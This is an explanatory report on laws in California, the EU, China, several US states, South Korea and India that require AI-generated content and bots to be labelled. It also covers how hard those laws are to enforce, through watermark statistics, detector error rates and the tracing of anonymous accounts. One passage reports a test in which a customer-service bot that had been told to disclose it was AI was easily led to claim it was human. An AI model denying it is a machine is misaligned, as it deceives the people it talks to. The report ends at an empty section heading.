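# Laws that require machine-generated posts and messages to be labelled, and whether they can be enforced

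## What the labelling laws require, and of whom

AI labelling laws require people and companies to disclose that a machine wrote a message, runs an account or made a picture. California passed the first such state law in the United States in 2018, against automated accounts that pose as people to sell goods or sway votes. China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025, South Korea's AI law in January 2026, India's rules in February 2026 and the European Union's transparency article in August 2026. All of these laws respond to the worry that people can no longer tell machine output from human work. Their coverage varies widely, and several do not cover ordinary written posts.

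### Four duties, and who bears them

Chatbot disclosure means telling people that they are talking to an AI system, as a bank might in the first line of its support chat. A bot label identifies a social network account that posts and replies without anyone typing, for example with the words "automated account" on its profile. A visible label is one that a reader, viewer or listener can perceive, such as a notice above an AI-written summary of a council vote on a local news site. A machine-readable mark is a signal that people cannot see but software can read, such as one that an image generator writes into each file. It may be a watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself, or provenance metadata, which is a signed record attached to the file that states how and with what tool someone made it.

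A law can impose any one of these duties without the others. The choice matters to readers because they learn nothing from a hidden mark until a program reads it and displays the result.

Legislators also place the duties on different parties. A provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, like the company behind an image generator. A deployer uses the system to talk to people or publish content, like an advertising agency that uses the generator to fake a celebrity endorsement. A platform carries the content, like the social network where the advertisement appears. One company can hold all three roles, as Meta does when it runs its own chatbot on its own network.

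Open-weight models fit this scheme badly. The developer of such a model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download and run them. The developer then doesn't see or control what the model produces, and the person running it may be provider, deployer and user at once. The laws differ on whether publishing the parameters creates a labelling duty.

### The BOT Act

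California's law is the oldest and narrowest of the group. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), known as the BOT Act and operative since 1 July 2019, counts an automated online account as a bot if software, not a person, is behind everything it posts or does, or very nearly everything. Running a bot is lawful. To establish an offence, a prosecutor must prove that the user contacted someone in California online through a bot, intended to hide that it was a machine, and knowingly tried to deceive that person about the content of the messages in order to bring about a sale or purchase or to influence a vote in an election.

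Running fifty automated accounts that pose as a mattress company's satisfied customers would fit the offence. The Act would not apply if the same accounts argued about zoning, with nothing for sale and no vote approaching, even if they passed for local residents. Read literally, it also would not apply to accounts that hid their nature but told the truth about the mattress, because the deception must extend to the content. The company can also avoid liability by disclosing that the accounts are bots, provided the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bots contact.

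The Act imposes no duty on platforms or web hosts. Its prohibition covers any public-facing website or app. A summary on JD Supra describes the Act as applying only to sites with at least ten million monthly US visitors, but that figure comes from the statutory definition of "online platform", a term the prohibition does not use. The Act sets no penalty of its own and gives private citizens no right to sue under it. As JD Supra notes, the Attorney General enforces it through the state's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

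Legislators have since considered wider duties. *AB 410* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) analysed a bill to require disclosure from any bot that a reasonable person could take for human, whatever its purpose. A much smaller extension did become law. The bills signed on 30 September 2026 include a rule that public comments at local government meetings must come from real people (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026).

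### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Its current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, has three relevant paragraphs, which roughly cover conversation, hidden marks and visible labels. They also bind companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the time of the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply where this is already obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt, unless the public uses them to report offences.

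The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) allow the obviousness exception only when an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with AI. The exception covers a coding assistant open only to professional developers, but not a help-desk chatbot for the general public. Where disclosure is required, one prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a notice in the terms and conditions, a watermark or the bare word "assistant" is not. Companion apps and services that give financial or health advice are likely to need periodic reminders, and every covered system must disclose that it is AI when a user asks.

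The guidelines list bots on social networks among their examples of covered systems. They also list AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as making a booking or negotiating a contract. An agent has to disclose that it is artificial and which person it acts for. But interaction here means a two-way exchange, so a program that publishes posts and cannot respond to anyone seems to fall outside paragraph 1. A person who copies a chatbot's answer into a post also seems to fall outside it, because a person then delivers the text.

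Someone who connects a downloaded model to a social-media account, rather than buying a finished bot from a company, is arguably a provider under the AI Act. The Act's definition of a provider includes natural persons who develop a system and put it into service under their own name, and the Commission gives the example of an organisation that builds a chatbot for its own use. If so, the Act's exemption for personal use would not cover the hobbyist, because it applies only to deployers.

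Paragraph 2 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make the output detectable as AI-made. The technique must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost and the state of the art. Systems are exempt if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially change the user's input. The European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, also excludes source code, short strings of characters and output that only other machines process. The duty now also applies to systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, which had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

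Paragraph 4 requires deployers to add visible labels. Anyone who uses AI to make a deep fake (an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic) must disclose that it is artificial. The provider's hidden mark does not satisfy this duty, because the audience must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, the deployer may disclose the use of AI in a way that does not spoil the work.

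Paragraph 4 also covers text, but only text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The Commission reads that phrase broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and scientific developments under public debate. Under a similarly broad exemption, the text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Review means that someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance, so a spell-check does not count. A newspaper does not have to label an AI-drafted report on the budget if its editor checks the substance and takes editorial responsibility for it. The duty therefore applies mostly to unattended publishing, such as a site that generates articles and posts them before anyone has read them.

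Paragraph 4 does not bind individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission includes here people who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Regular economic benefit ends the exemption, so an influencer who earns a steady income from such posts is a deployer. Platforms that only carry other people's content have no duty under Article 50. In the guidelines, the Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve marks and labels, and it left open what other EU law, in particular the Digital Services Act, may require of them.

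Open-source AI systems are not exempt from Article 50. A free, downloadable chatbot or image generator counts as an AI system, so its provider must comply. A model on its own is a component of a system, and the Commission says the article does not cover developers who publish only a model, though it encourages them to build in marking. The duty falls on whoever turns the model into a working system and offers it under their own name.

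Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, with some allowance for smaller firms. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. The Commission's AI Office has authority only in limited cases, chiefly where one company supplies both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

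The guidelines on the Act are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July 2026 but postponed formal adoption until all language versions were ready. The guidelines apply only from their adoption. The code of practice on marking and labelling is voluntary, and around 190 organisations had signed it by 31 July, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance with paragraphs 2 and 4, while other companies must find their own way to do so and may face more requests for information. The code does not cover chatbot disclosure.

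### The California AI Transparency Act

California's legislature passed this Act in 2024 as SB 942 and extended it in 2025 through AB 853. When the Act took effect on 2 August 2026, it applied to generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. SB 1000 rewrote the Act and removed that threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), now defines a covered provider as anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California.

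SB 1000 also removed the Act's only provision on visible labels, which required providers to offer users the option of adding a perceptible notice to their images, video and audio. The legislature reasoned in the bill's findings that visible and hidden information can conflict, and that such conflicts damage trust in both.

To the extent technically feasible, a provider must still mark every image, video or audio file that its system creates or alters with a hidden disclosure of the provider's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Cropping, resizing and similar minor changes do not trigger the duty. The mark must be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", and it must work with a free verification tool that the provider either runs itself or gets from a third party. Although the statutory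 definition of a generative AI system mentions text, the provisions on marks and verification cover only images, video and audio, so text need not be marked.

There are few exemptions. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the earlier Act exempted television, streaming, films, video games and interactive experiences, so long as users did not generate the content, but only the exemption for video games remains. Systems that primarily serve people with disabilities as assistive technology are exempt until 2029. A provider who licenses a system to others must tell them of their obligations. If the provider learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to end the licence or send a formal notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to repair or withdraw the system and report back. The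 provider has no duty to look for such cases.

Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation. The Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel can sue. If a court counts one violation a day, a year of non-compliance would cost $1.825 million, which is a serious sum for a small developer but a minor one for a large developer. The EU's maximum fine for a company with 100 billion euros in turnover is 3 billion euros.

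Further duties begin on 1 January 2027. One applies to large online platforms, meaning social networks, file-sharing services, mass messaging services and search engines that exceeded two million unique monthly users over the preceding year (Mayer Brown, 2025). Its current wording is in AB 2713, another bill of 30 September 2026 (text in CalMatters, 2026). A platform must check content for provenance data, show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-made or as a camera recording, and let them inspect the data. It must not knowingly remove the data. These requirements cover only data that meets widely adopted technical standards, and the provision does not require platforms to find AI content that carries no provenance data.

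Sites that host models for download also come under the Act on that date. AGORA's text of *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) forbids them to "knowingly make available" a generative system that does not place the required marks. They too owe $5,000 per violation, although the clause that counts each day as a separate violation does not name them. The Build's *SB 1000*, an August 2026 commentary on a late draft, examined how removing the million-user threshold affects this provision. Under the threshold, a hosting site had to consider models from perhaps a dozen companies. Now the prohibition covers non-compliant models from anybody, including a hobbyist's modified image generator. The commentary also found the text unclear on whether an open-weight model can comply at all, since anyone who has the parameters can remove the marking step. SB 1000 as enacted does not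 settle whether the words "technically feasible" excuse such models or whether publishing them breaks the law.

The Act also covers phones, cameras and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028. Their makers must have them embed provenance data in recordings by default, as far as feasible, and let users decide whether to include it. This part of the Act marks genuine recordings rather than machine-generated ones.

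### China's labelling measures

China has the most extensive scheme. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. The measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, and require both visible and hidden labels.

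Providers add both a visible label and a hidden one. The visible label is required for services that could confuse the public, including chatbots and programs that write like a person. For text, it is either words or a symbol at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, or a notice in the interface around the text. The hidden label goes in the file's metadata and identifies the content as synthetic, along with the provider that made it and a reference number. The agencies encourage watermarks but do not require them.

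Platforms must check the metadata of what users upload. If it shows AI origin, the platform labels the post as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user declares the content synthetic, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated content. Neither Article 50 nor the California Act has an equivalent of this last duty, which requires platforms to judge unmarked content for themselves. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate content with AI, and check the labelling material of those that do.

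The Measures also require anyone who publishes AI-made content through an online service to declare it and use the service's labelling function, with no exemption for private individuals. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. A user can lawfully obtain output without a visible label only by requesting it from the provider, which must then set out the user's labelling responsibility in the user agreement and keep a record for at least six months. The Measures set no fines of their own and leave sanctions to the agencies' powers under existing law.

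### Chatbot laws in the US states

Several American states regulate the conversation and leave content alone. Their statutes differ mainly in when the disclosure has to come.

Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, as amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must say so if the consumer clearly asks whether the other party is human. Members of licensed occupations must disclose it even if nobody asks in high-risk interactions, such as those involving health data and personal advice. The state's consumer protection division can fine violators up to $2,500 per violation.

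Utah's H.B. 452, in force since May 2025, requires a mental-health chatbot to disclose that it is not human before the user can reach its features, again when the user returns after seven days away, and whenever the user asks. The fine per violation is the same.

New York's law on AI companions, systems that simulate a sustained personal relationship, has applied since 5 November 2025. At the start of an interaction, operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, though they need not do so more than once a day. They must repeat the notice at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a notice only where a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and three-hourly reminders only for users the operator knows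 to be minors. Injured users can bring their own lawsuits under the California law, which is rare in this field.

None of these statutes covers posts on social networks. They protect people who are talking to a company's system, and the company is easy to identify because it is selling something.

### South Korea and India

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses that offer generative AI to tell users in advance that a service uses it and to mark the output as AI-made. For realistic synthetic sound, images and video, the notice must be clearly recognisable. The duty falls on AI businesses, so a person who only uses a chatbot and posts the result does not have to label it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

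India's amended rules for internet intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic audio or video must label it prominently and embed lasting provenance data where feasible. Large social networks must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, verify the answer by technical means and display a label if it is. A network that knowingly neglects these duties risks losing its legal immunity for what users post, which could cost a large platform far more than a fixed fine. The rules cover audio and visual material but not plain text.

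### Which laws reach an ordinary text post

The test case is a short, text-only social media post generated by an AI model. Only China's Measures place a general duty on both the person who posts it and the platform that carries it. The EU partly covers such posts by requiring the AI provider to add a hidden mark.

| Law | Does it reach an AI-written text post? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| BOT Act (California) | Only from an automated account that deceives in order to sell or to influence a vote | The person using the bot |
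| EU Article 50(1) | Only where the account is a bot able to converse with people | The provider of the bot |
| EU Article 50(2) | Yes, by a machine-readable mark, apart from very short strings and standard editing | The provider of the AI system |
| EU Article 50(4) | Only if the post informs the public on a matter of public interest, has had no human review or lacks an editorially responsible publisher, and is not personal use | The deployer |
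| California AI Transparency Act | No; images, video and audio only | Nobody |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | The provider, the platform and the user |
| Utah, New York and California chatbot laws | No; conversations only | Nobody |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, when the service generates the text; no duty attaches to posting it | The AI business |
| India's intermediary rules | No; audio and visual material only | Nobody |

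## What it takes to find, prove and punish a missing label

To enforce a labelling law, somebody has to notice that a label is missing, prove that a machine made the content, and reach the person who should have labelled it. This is fairly easy when a company runs a chatbot on its own website, but much harder when an anonymous account posts forty words about a ballot measure.

### Testing a chatbot and judging a post

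An inspector can test a public chatbot by opening the chat as a customer would, saving a copy of the first screen, and asking whether she is talking to a person. If Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies and nothing on the screen mentions AI, she already has most of her case. She rarely needs to prove that a machine wrote the replies, because the company bought or built the software and has records of it. She can identify the company from its website. Checking New York's three-hour reminder takes more time but no more skill.

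One chat may still not show whether a bot complies, because a model's answers vary with the conversation. In its analysis of the bill to widen the BOT Act, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2024 test by the magazine WIRED of a customer-service bot from Bland AI. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but in a mock call from a dermatology office, WIRED easily got it to claim that it was human. An inspector checking such answers has to try many phrasings. A fixed banner or a scripted first message is easier to check and, as the committee points out, simple to program.

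The forty-word post gives an inspector much less evidence. Human posts have no AI label, so an unlabelled machine post looks like a lawful human one. The committee cites work by Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues, who found that most people in a study of 1,000 could not tell human posts from a bot's. The same researchers set up accounts run by AI models, and the platforms neither detected nor removed them. Platforms do catch many fake accounts. Meta took action against 1.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024, but still estimated that about 3% of its accounts were fake. For Twitter in 2022, the committee gives a bot share of between 25% and 68%, a range too wide to be very informative.

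Suspicion therefore tends to start with how accounts behave rather than what their posts say. An account may post every four minutes through the night, or fifty accounts may praise the same mattress in the same week. Such patterns point to automation, which matters under the BOT Act, but they are weaker evidence that AI wrote the text, which matters under a law that requires labels on AI content.

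### Provenance metadata

Once somebody suspects a post, proof that a machine made it can come from provenance metadata, a watermark or a detector.

Metadata is the most informative of these when it is present. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Its steering committee includes Google, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press, according to *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), a study of policy documents on marking AI content. The cryptographic signature on a C2PA record reveals any later change to the record. If an investigator opens an unlabelled campaign picture and finds a record that names an image generator, the investigator needs little more to show that the picture was machine-generated.

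An investigator learns almost nothing from a missing metadata record, since most human work has none either. Metadata also has to be stored in a file, and a text post is usually just words submitted without one, so proof about text has to come from the words themselves.

### How a text watermark works, and how much text it needs

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) is the standard account of text watermarking. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking software feeds the previous token into a random number generator and uses the result to split the model's vocabulary into a favoured ("green") list and a disfavoured ("red") one. It then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model picks them more often than expected by chance. Readers see ordinary prose, but a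 tester who knows the rule can rebuild the lists from the text, without access to the model, and count the green tokens.

A person who knows nothing of the lists should land on green tokens only at the chance rate. The test measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance, and the bottom is how much the count normally varies by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as watermarked when z exceeds 4. About 3 in 100,000 human-written texts should exceed that threshold.

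Suppose the two lists are equally long, so that γ is 0.5, and the watermarked model picks green tokens 65% of the time. A 200-token passage, or roughly 150 words, then has 130 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation is about 7.07, so z is 4.24, high enough for the test to flag the passage as machine-written. A 20-token post has 13 green tokens, compared with 10 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 2.24, so z is only 1.34. Human writing would have 13 or more green tokens out of 20 about 13% of the time, so the test cannot prove that such a post was machine-made, and no regulator could fine anyone on that evidence.

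At these settings the formula reduces to z = 0.3√T, so a text needs about 178 tokens to reach z = 4. A text with a stronger watermark needs fewer. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested theirs on 200-token news-style passages, about 80% of the tokens were green and the test detected 98.4% of the passages. At that strength, a text needs about 45 tokens.

| Length of text | z with 65% green tokens | z with 80% green tokens |
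|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens (a one-line reply) | 1.34 | 2.68 |
| 60 tokens (roughly a 280-character post) | 2.32 | 4.65 |
| 200 tokens (a long paragraph) | 4.24 | 8.49 |

A full-length post may therefore be long enough for a strong watermark to be detected, but a one-line reply is too short. In theory a provider could ban red tokens altogether, which would reduce the length needed to 16 tokens, but then the model could not write "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" was on the red list. Predictable text is hard to watermark even with milder methods, because the software can only steer the model where it has a real choice of words. Most of the passages that the test missed were predictable, and typically the model was repeating a text it had memorised.

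An investigator could also pool posts. Ten 20-token posts from one account make 200 tokens, and if the same watermarked model wrote all of them, the pooled z is back at about 4.24. That would be evidence about the account rather than any single post, so it suits a bot law better than a law that requires a label on each item. If the account's owner writes half the posts, the share of green tokens drops to 57.5%, and the investigator needs about 36 posts of that length instead of nine or ten.

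All of this assumes that the investigator has the right test. Each provider's watermark needs its own test, which in many schemes requires a secret key. As of September 2025, Fábrega and colleagues knew of three companies that had deployed invisible watermarks (Google, Meta and Amazon), and only Amazon let the public check for them. OpenAI had developed a watermark for text but decided not to use it. If one company's test finds no watermark, another company's model, or a model with no watermark, may still have written the post.

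Marks can also disappear through ordinary handling or deliberate removal, and no known technique rules out either. Forgery could matter just as much in court. Fábrega and colleagues warn that the vast majority of current marks can be forged, so an accused person could argue that somebody else put the mark there. Even a genuine text watermark holds only a few bits of information, so it can show that a particular company's model produced the words but is unlikely to identify the customer who asked for them.

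### How accurate detectors are

A detector does not need a mark in the text. It scores the text on features that tend to differ between human and machine writing, such as how predictable each word is, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also wrongly flags more human writing.

The best commercial detectors now make few mistakes on passages of several hundred words. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human passages, ranging from restaurant reviews to excerpts from novels, and on matching passages from four AI models. None of the three wrongly flagged more than 2.4% of the human passages in any genre, and Pangram stayed below 1%. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78%. These results somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy,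 because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold to suit the same passages they used to score it.

Later tests that used the detectors' own verdicts gave similar results. The research organisation Epoch AI ran the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19. Each detector missed at most 1% of the AI text generated with a simple prompt. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran the newest Pangram model on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text online, and it wrongly flagged two.

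The detectors do worse the less a text resembles a plain English essay. In Epoch AI's tests, they missed between 10% and 18% of texts in which the models imitated a particular author, and about a quarter or more of the AI-written scientific texts. Pangram's commercial model caught only 71% of the AI-written texts in a non-English benchmark that Visokay and colleagues used. They also tried a free version, with its threshold set to give 1% false alarms on test data. On real web pages from before 2022, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language.

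Free detectors differ so much that the choice of tool can decide who is accused. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers of English had written before ChatGPT existed. One detector flagged none of them and another flagged all of them. Polishing by human editors raised the manuscripts' scores on some detectors and lowered them on others. The risk to non-native writers has been known since 2023, when Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by such writers. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, cautions that this result may not hold for current systems. It probably doesn't hold for the best commercial ones, but a small agency using a free tool could easily make similar errors.

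### Short texts

Social media posts are short, and the evidence conflicts on how well detectors work on short text. Jabarian and Imas found two of their three commercial detectors unsuitable for passages under 50 words, but the third, Pangram, largely kept its accuracy. In a later version of the paper, they describe Pangram's error rates on such passages as near zero. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of mathematical and scientific writing, found the newer Pangram 4 especially weak on short passages. Subject matter may explain the difference, since a writer has less choice of words in a proof than in a restaurant review. Neither result is about replies to a stranger's post.

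Detectors that average a score over all the tokens in a text tend to wrongly flag more human texts when the texts are short, because an average over fewer tokens is noisier. *How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) shows that if the typical human score stays the same at every length, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of 200-token human texts will wrongly flag about 12% of 50-token ones. Janga and Zhan tested this on Binoculars, a free detector, with a threshold meant to wrongly flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens. At 10 tokens, it wrongly flagged 29%.

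A regulator could set a separate threshold for each text length, which brings false alarms back to 5%, but the detector then catches few short machine texts. Binoculars, the best of the three detectors that Janga and Zhan tested, caught 59% of machine texts at 200 tokens and 10.5% at 10 tokens. They suggest that a detector should return no verdict when a text is too short, and advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone. They tested only free detectors, so a good commercial one may well do better.

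Classifiers trained on examples also have trouble with short texts. In the data behind *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the most common length was 14 words for machine texts that went undetected and 34 words for human texts that were wrongly flagged.

### What a flag proves

Suppose a platform carries a million posts a day and runs a detector that catches 90% of machine-made posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If 20% of the posts are machine-made, the detector correctly flags 180,000 of those 200,000 posts and wrongly flags 8,000 of the 800,000 human ones, so about 4% of its 188,000 flags are wrong. If only 2% are machine-made, it correctly flags 18,000 posts and wrongly flags 9,800, so 35% of its 27,800 flags are wrong. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second there are fewer machine-made posts to catch and more human posts to flag by mistake.

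Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with close to 30% for .com addresses and about 6% for .gov and .edu. A flag for AI text is therefore more likely to be correct on a commercial site than on a university's site.

The quality of the detector matters even more. If it wrongly flagged two posts in 20,000, as Pangram did with old web pages, about 100 of 18,100 flags would be wrong even at the 2% share. If it performed as Binoculars did on ten-token texts, 40,000 of 61,000 flags would be wrong at the 20% share. Nobody has shown that any detector is as accurate on one-line replies as Pangram is on web pages, so a regulator who assumed Pangram's error rate for such replies would be guessing.

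Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution set the highest rate of false accusations it can tolerate, then adjust the detector to stay under it. Pangram was the only detector they tested that remained useful at a cap of 0.5%. That cap is strict for a university that checks a few thousand essays, but on a platform with 800,000 human posts a day, it would allow 4,000 wrong flags daily.

A correct flag still doesn't prove a violation, because most labelling laws depend on more than who wrote the words. Article 50 exempts public-interest text if a human has reviewed it and a publisher takes editorial responsibility for it, and no detector can establish whether an editor checked a text. The BOT Act requires proof of intent to deceive. Detectors are also less reliable on text of mixed origin. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram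 rarely gave a plain "AI" verdict on essays from before ChatGPT. When the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts, Pangram's false alarms became much more common. GPTZero's rose tenfold when they accepted less confident verdicts as well.

A literary dispute from October 2026 suggests how a contested case might go. Days after the Caine Prize for African Writing announced its winner, a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the winning story as AI-generated. The organisers put the story under review and the author denied using AI. The case was still unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described it. The organisers had a whole short story and a named author who could answer questions. An investigator with one anonymous post has far less evidence, and would do better to treat a flag as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

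### What legislators have said about proof

Lawmakers have mostly left these problems to whoever enforces the law. Fábrega and colleagues read 43 legislative documents on marking AI content, nearly all of them American, from January 2022 to the start of January 2025. Seven had become law and 36 had failed. Of the 43, 26 put the duty to disclose on the people who use AI tools and 14 put it on the providers, with some putting it on both or neither. Five of the seven enacted laws put the duty on users, which greatly increases the number of people an agency has to watch. Many of the documents limited the duty to political advertising, where an agency can at least identify and locate the campaigns.

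Of the 43 documents, 22 name no penalty, 13 set a monetary one, and eight treat a violation as a breach of some existing law. Only two of the bills that call for a hidden mark, both from California, mention how anyone would detect it. Read literally, the others would allow a watermark that nobody could detect. Fábrega and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how anyone will determine violations, or how enforcement will account for the limits of the technology.

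The count of missing penalties overstates the problem, because most of these documents were drafts that lapsed at the end of a legislative session, and a law can be enforceable without naming a fine. The BOT Act, for example, can be enforced through California's unfair competition law. The lack of rules on proof is more serious, because it also affects laws with large fines. A large company that breaches Article 50 of the AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, but the Act does not set out how an authority should show that a machine wrote a particular paragraph.

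### Reaching the person responsible

The best evidence about an anonymous account is usually in the platform's own records. A platform may hold the email address or phone number used to sign up, the times and network addresses of logins, the software that submits the posts, and payment details if the account has bought advertising. These records can identify the operator, and can prove automation better than any analysis of the prose. If fifty supposed customers of the mattress company all log in from its marketing office, investigators don't need to test the posts for a watermark. An AI provider's records may also help, if investigators can work out which provider to ask.

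A subpoena is a legal order to hand over records or testimony. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets government investigators use one to get basic subscriber details, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of private messages. Private plaintiffs can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make the platform identify him. Courts commonly require evidence of a valid claim first, as a California appeals court did in *Krinsky v. Doe 6* in 2008. A plaintiff may then be stuck, because she needs the platform's records to prove the account is a bot but can't get them without some proof. Government investigators usually have to meet a lower standard, though the records may lead only to a throwaway email address or to an operator abroad. Identifying account holders also takes away their anonymity, which was one of the objections to California's wider bot bill.

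Complaints mainly help authorities notice missing labels. Article 85 of the AI Act allows anyone who believes that somebody has broken the Act to complain to a market surveillance authority. The most useful complaints are likely to come from insiders and rivals. A former employee who can describe how the company ran its fifty accounts gives the authority a reason to investigate, proof, and the name of the company responsible. A reader who only finds a post suspicious gives it very little to work with, and an agency that invited such complaints would receive many about posts written by people.

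Private suits add enforcers whom the state does not have to pay, and they give plaintiffs access to a defendant's internal records, but few labelling laws allow them. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out amendments to AB 410 that would have let the Attorney General and local prosecutors, but not private citizens, sue for $1,000 per violation. Even where private suits are allowed, someone who read an unlabelled post has usually lost nothing that a court could easily measure, so few people would sue unless the law set the damages in advance.

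Audits avoid the problem of proof, because the auditor knows where the content came from. To check a provider, she generates a thousand images or paragraphs with its system and counts how many have the required mark. EU product-safety rules, which also apply to AI systems, let authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, so the provider need not know it is being tested. To check a platform, she uploads marked content and looks for the label, as outside researchers have already done. Jabarian and Imas also want regular public audits of detectors, like stress tests for banks, because models and evasion tools keep changing and last year's error rates may no longer hold. But an audit requires a company with a system to test, so this method does not work against the owner of a single anonymous account.

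## The case that large operators can be made to label

A regulator can avoid most of the work of tracing anonymous accounts by applying labelling rules to the companies whose systems write the posts and the platforms that carry them. Supporters of this approach accept that some users will always evade a labelling law, but they argue that evasion matters much less if a handful of companies make or carry most of the machine-made content that the public sees.

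### Why size makes enforcement easier

A few services have a very large share of users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Alphabet reported in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. In China, 602 million people use generative AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Most of the best-known services there belong to large technology companies.

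Large operators have offices, revenue and products they want to keep selling. Google is not going to abandon Gemini to escape a fine, whereas a mattress company that posts as fifty fake customers can delete those accounts and open fifty more.

Large operators have engineers who can change a product once so that it labels everything it makes afterwards. If ten million people use an image generator, a duty on users works only if all of them remember to comply. The provider can meet a labelling duty with one software release, which also labels the pictures of users who would rather not have them labelled. The regulator can then audit the product without using a detector or identifying users.

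Several legislatures have applied this reasoning by setting size thresholds. California had one for AI providers until September 2026 and still has one for platforms, and India requires only large social networks to verify what uploaders declare. A threshold gives an agency a short list of companies to inspect and spares small firms the expense of complying. Even without one, an agency with few inspectors will probably start with the largest companies.

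However, user numbers are an imperfect measure of concentration, because labelling laws concern the content in circulation. People who want to deceive have a reason to avoid services that mark their output, so the large providers' share of deceptive content is probably lower than their share of users. The argument is also weaker for text than for pictures. A chatbot company can put a notice around every answer, but someone can copy the text into a post without the notice.

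### China's enforcement record

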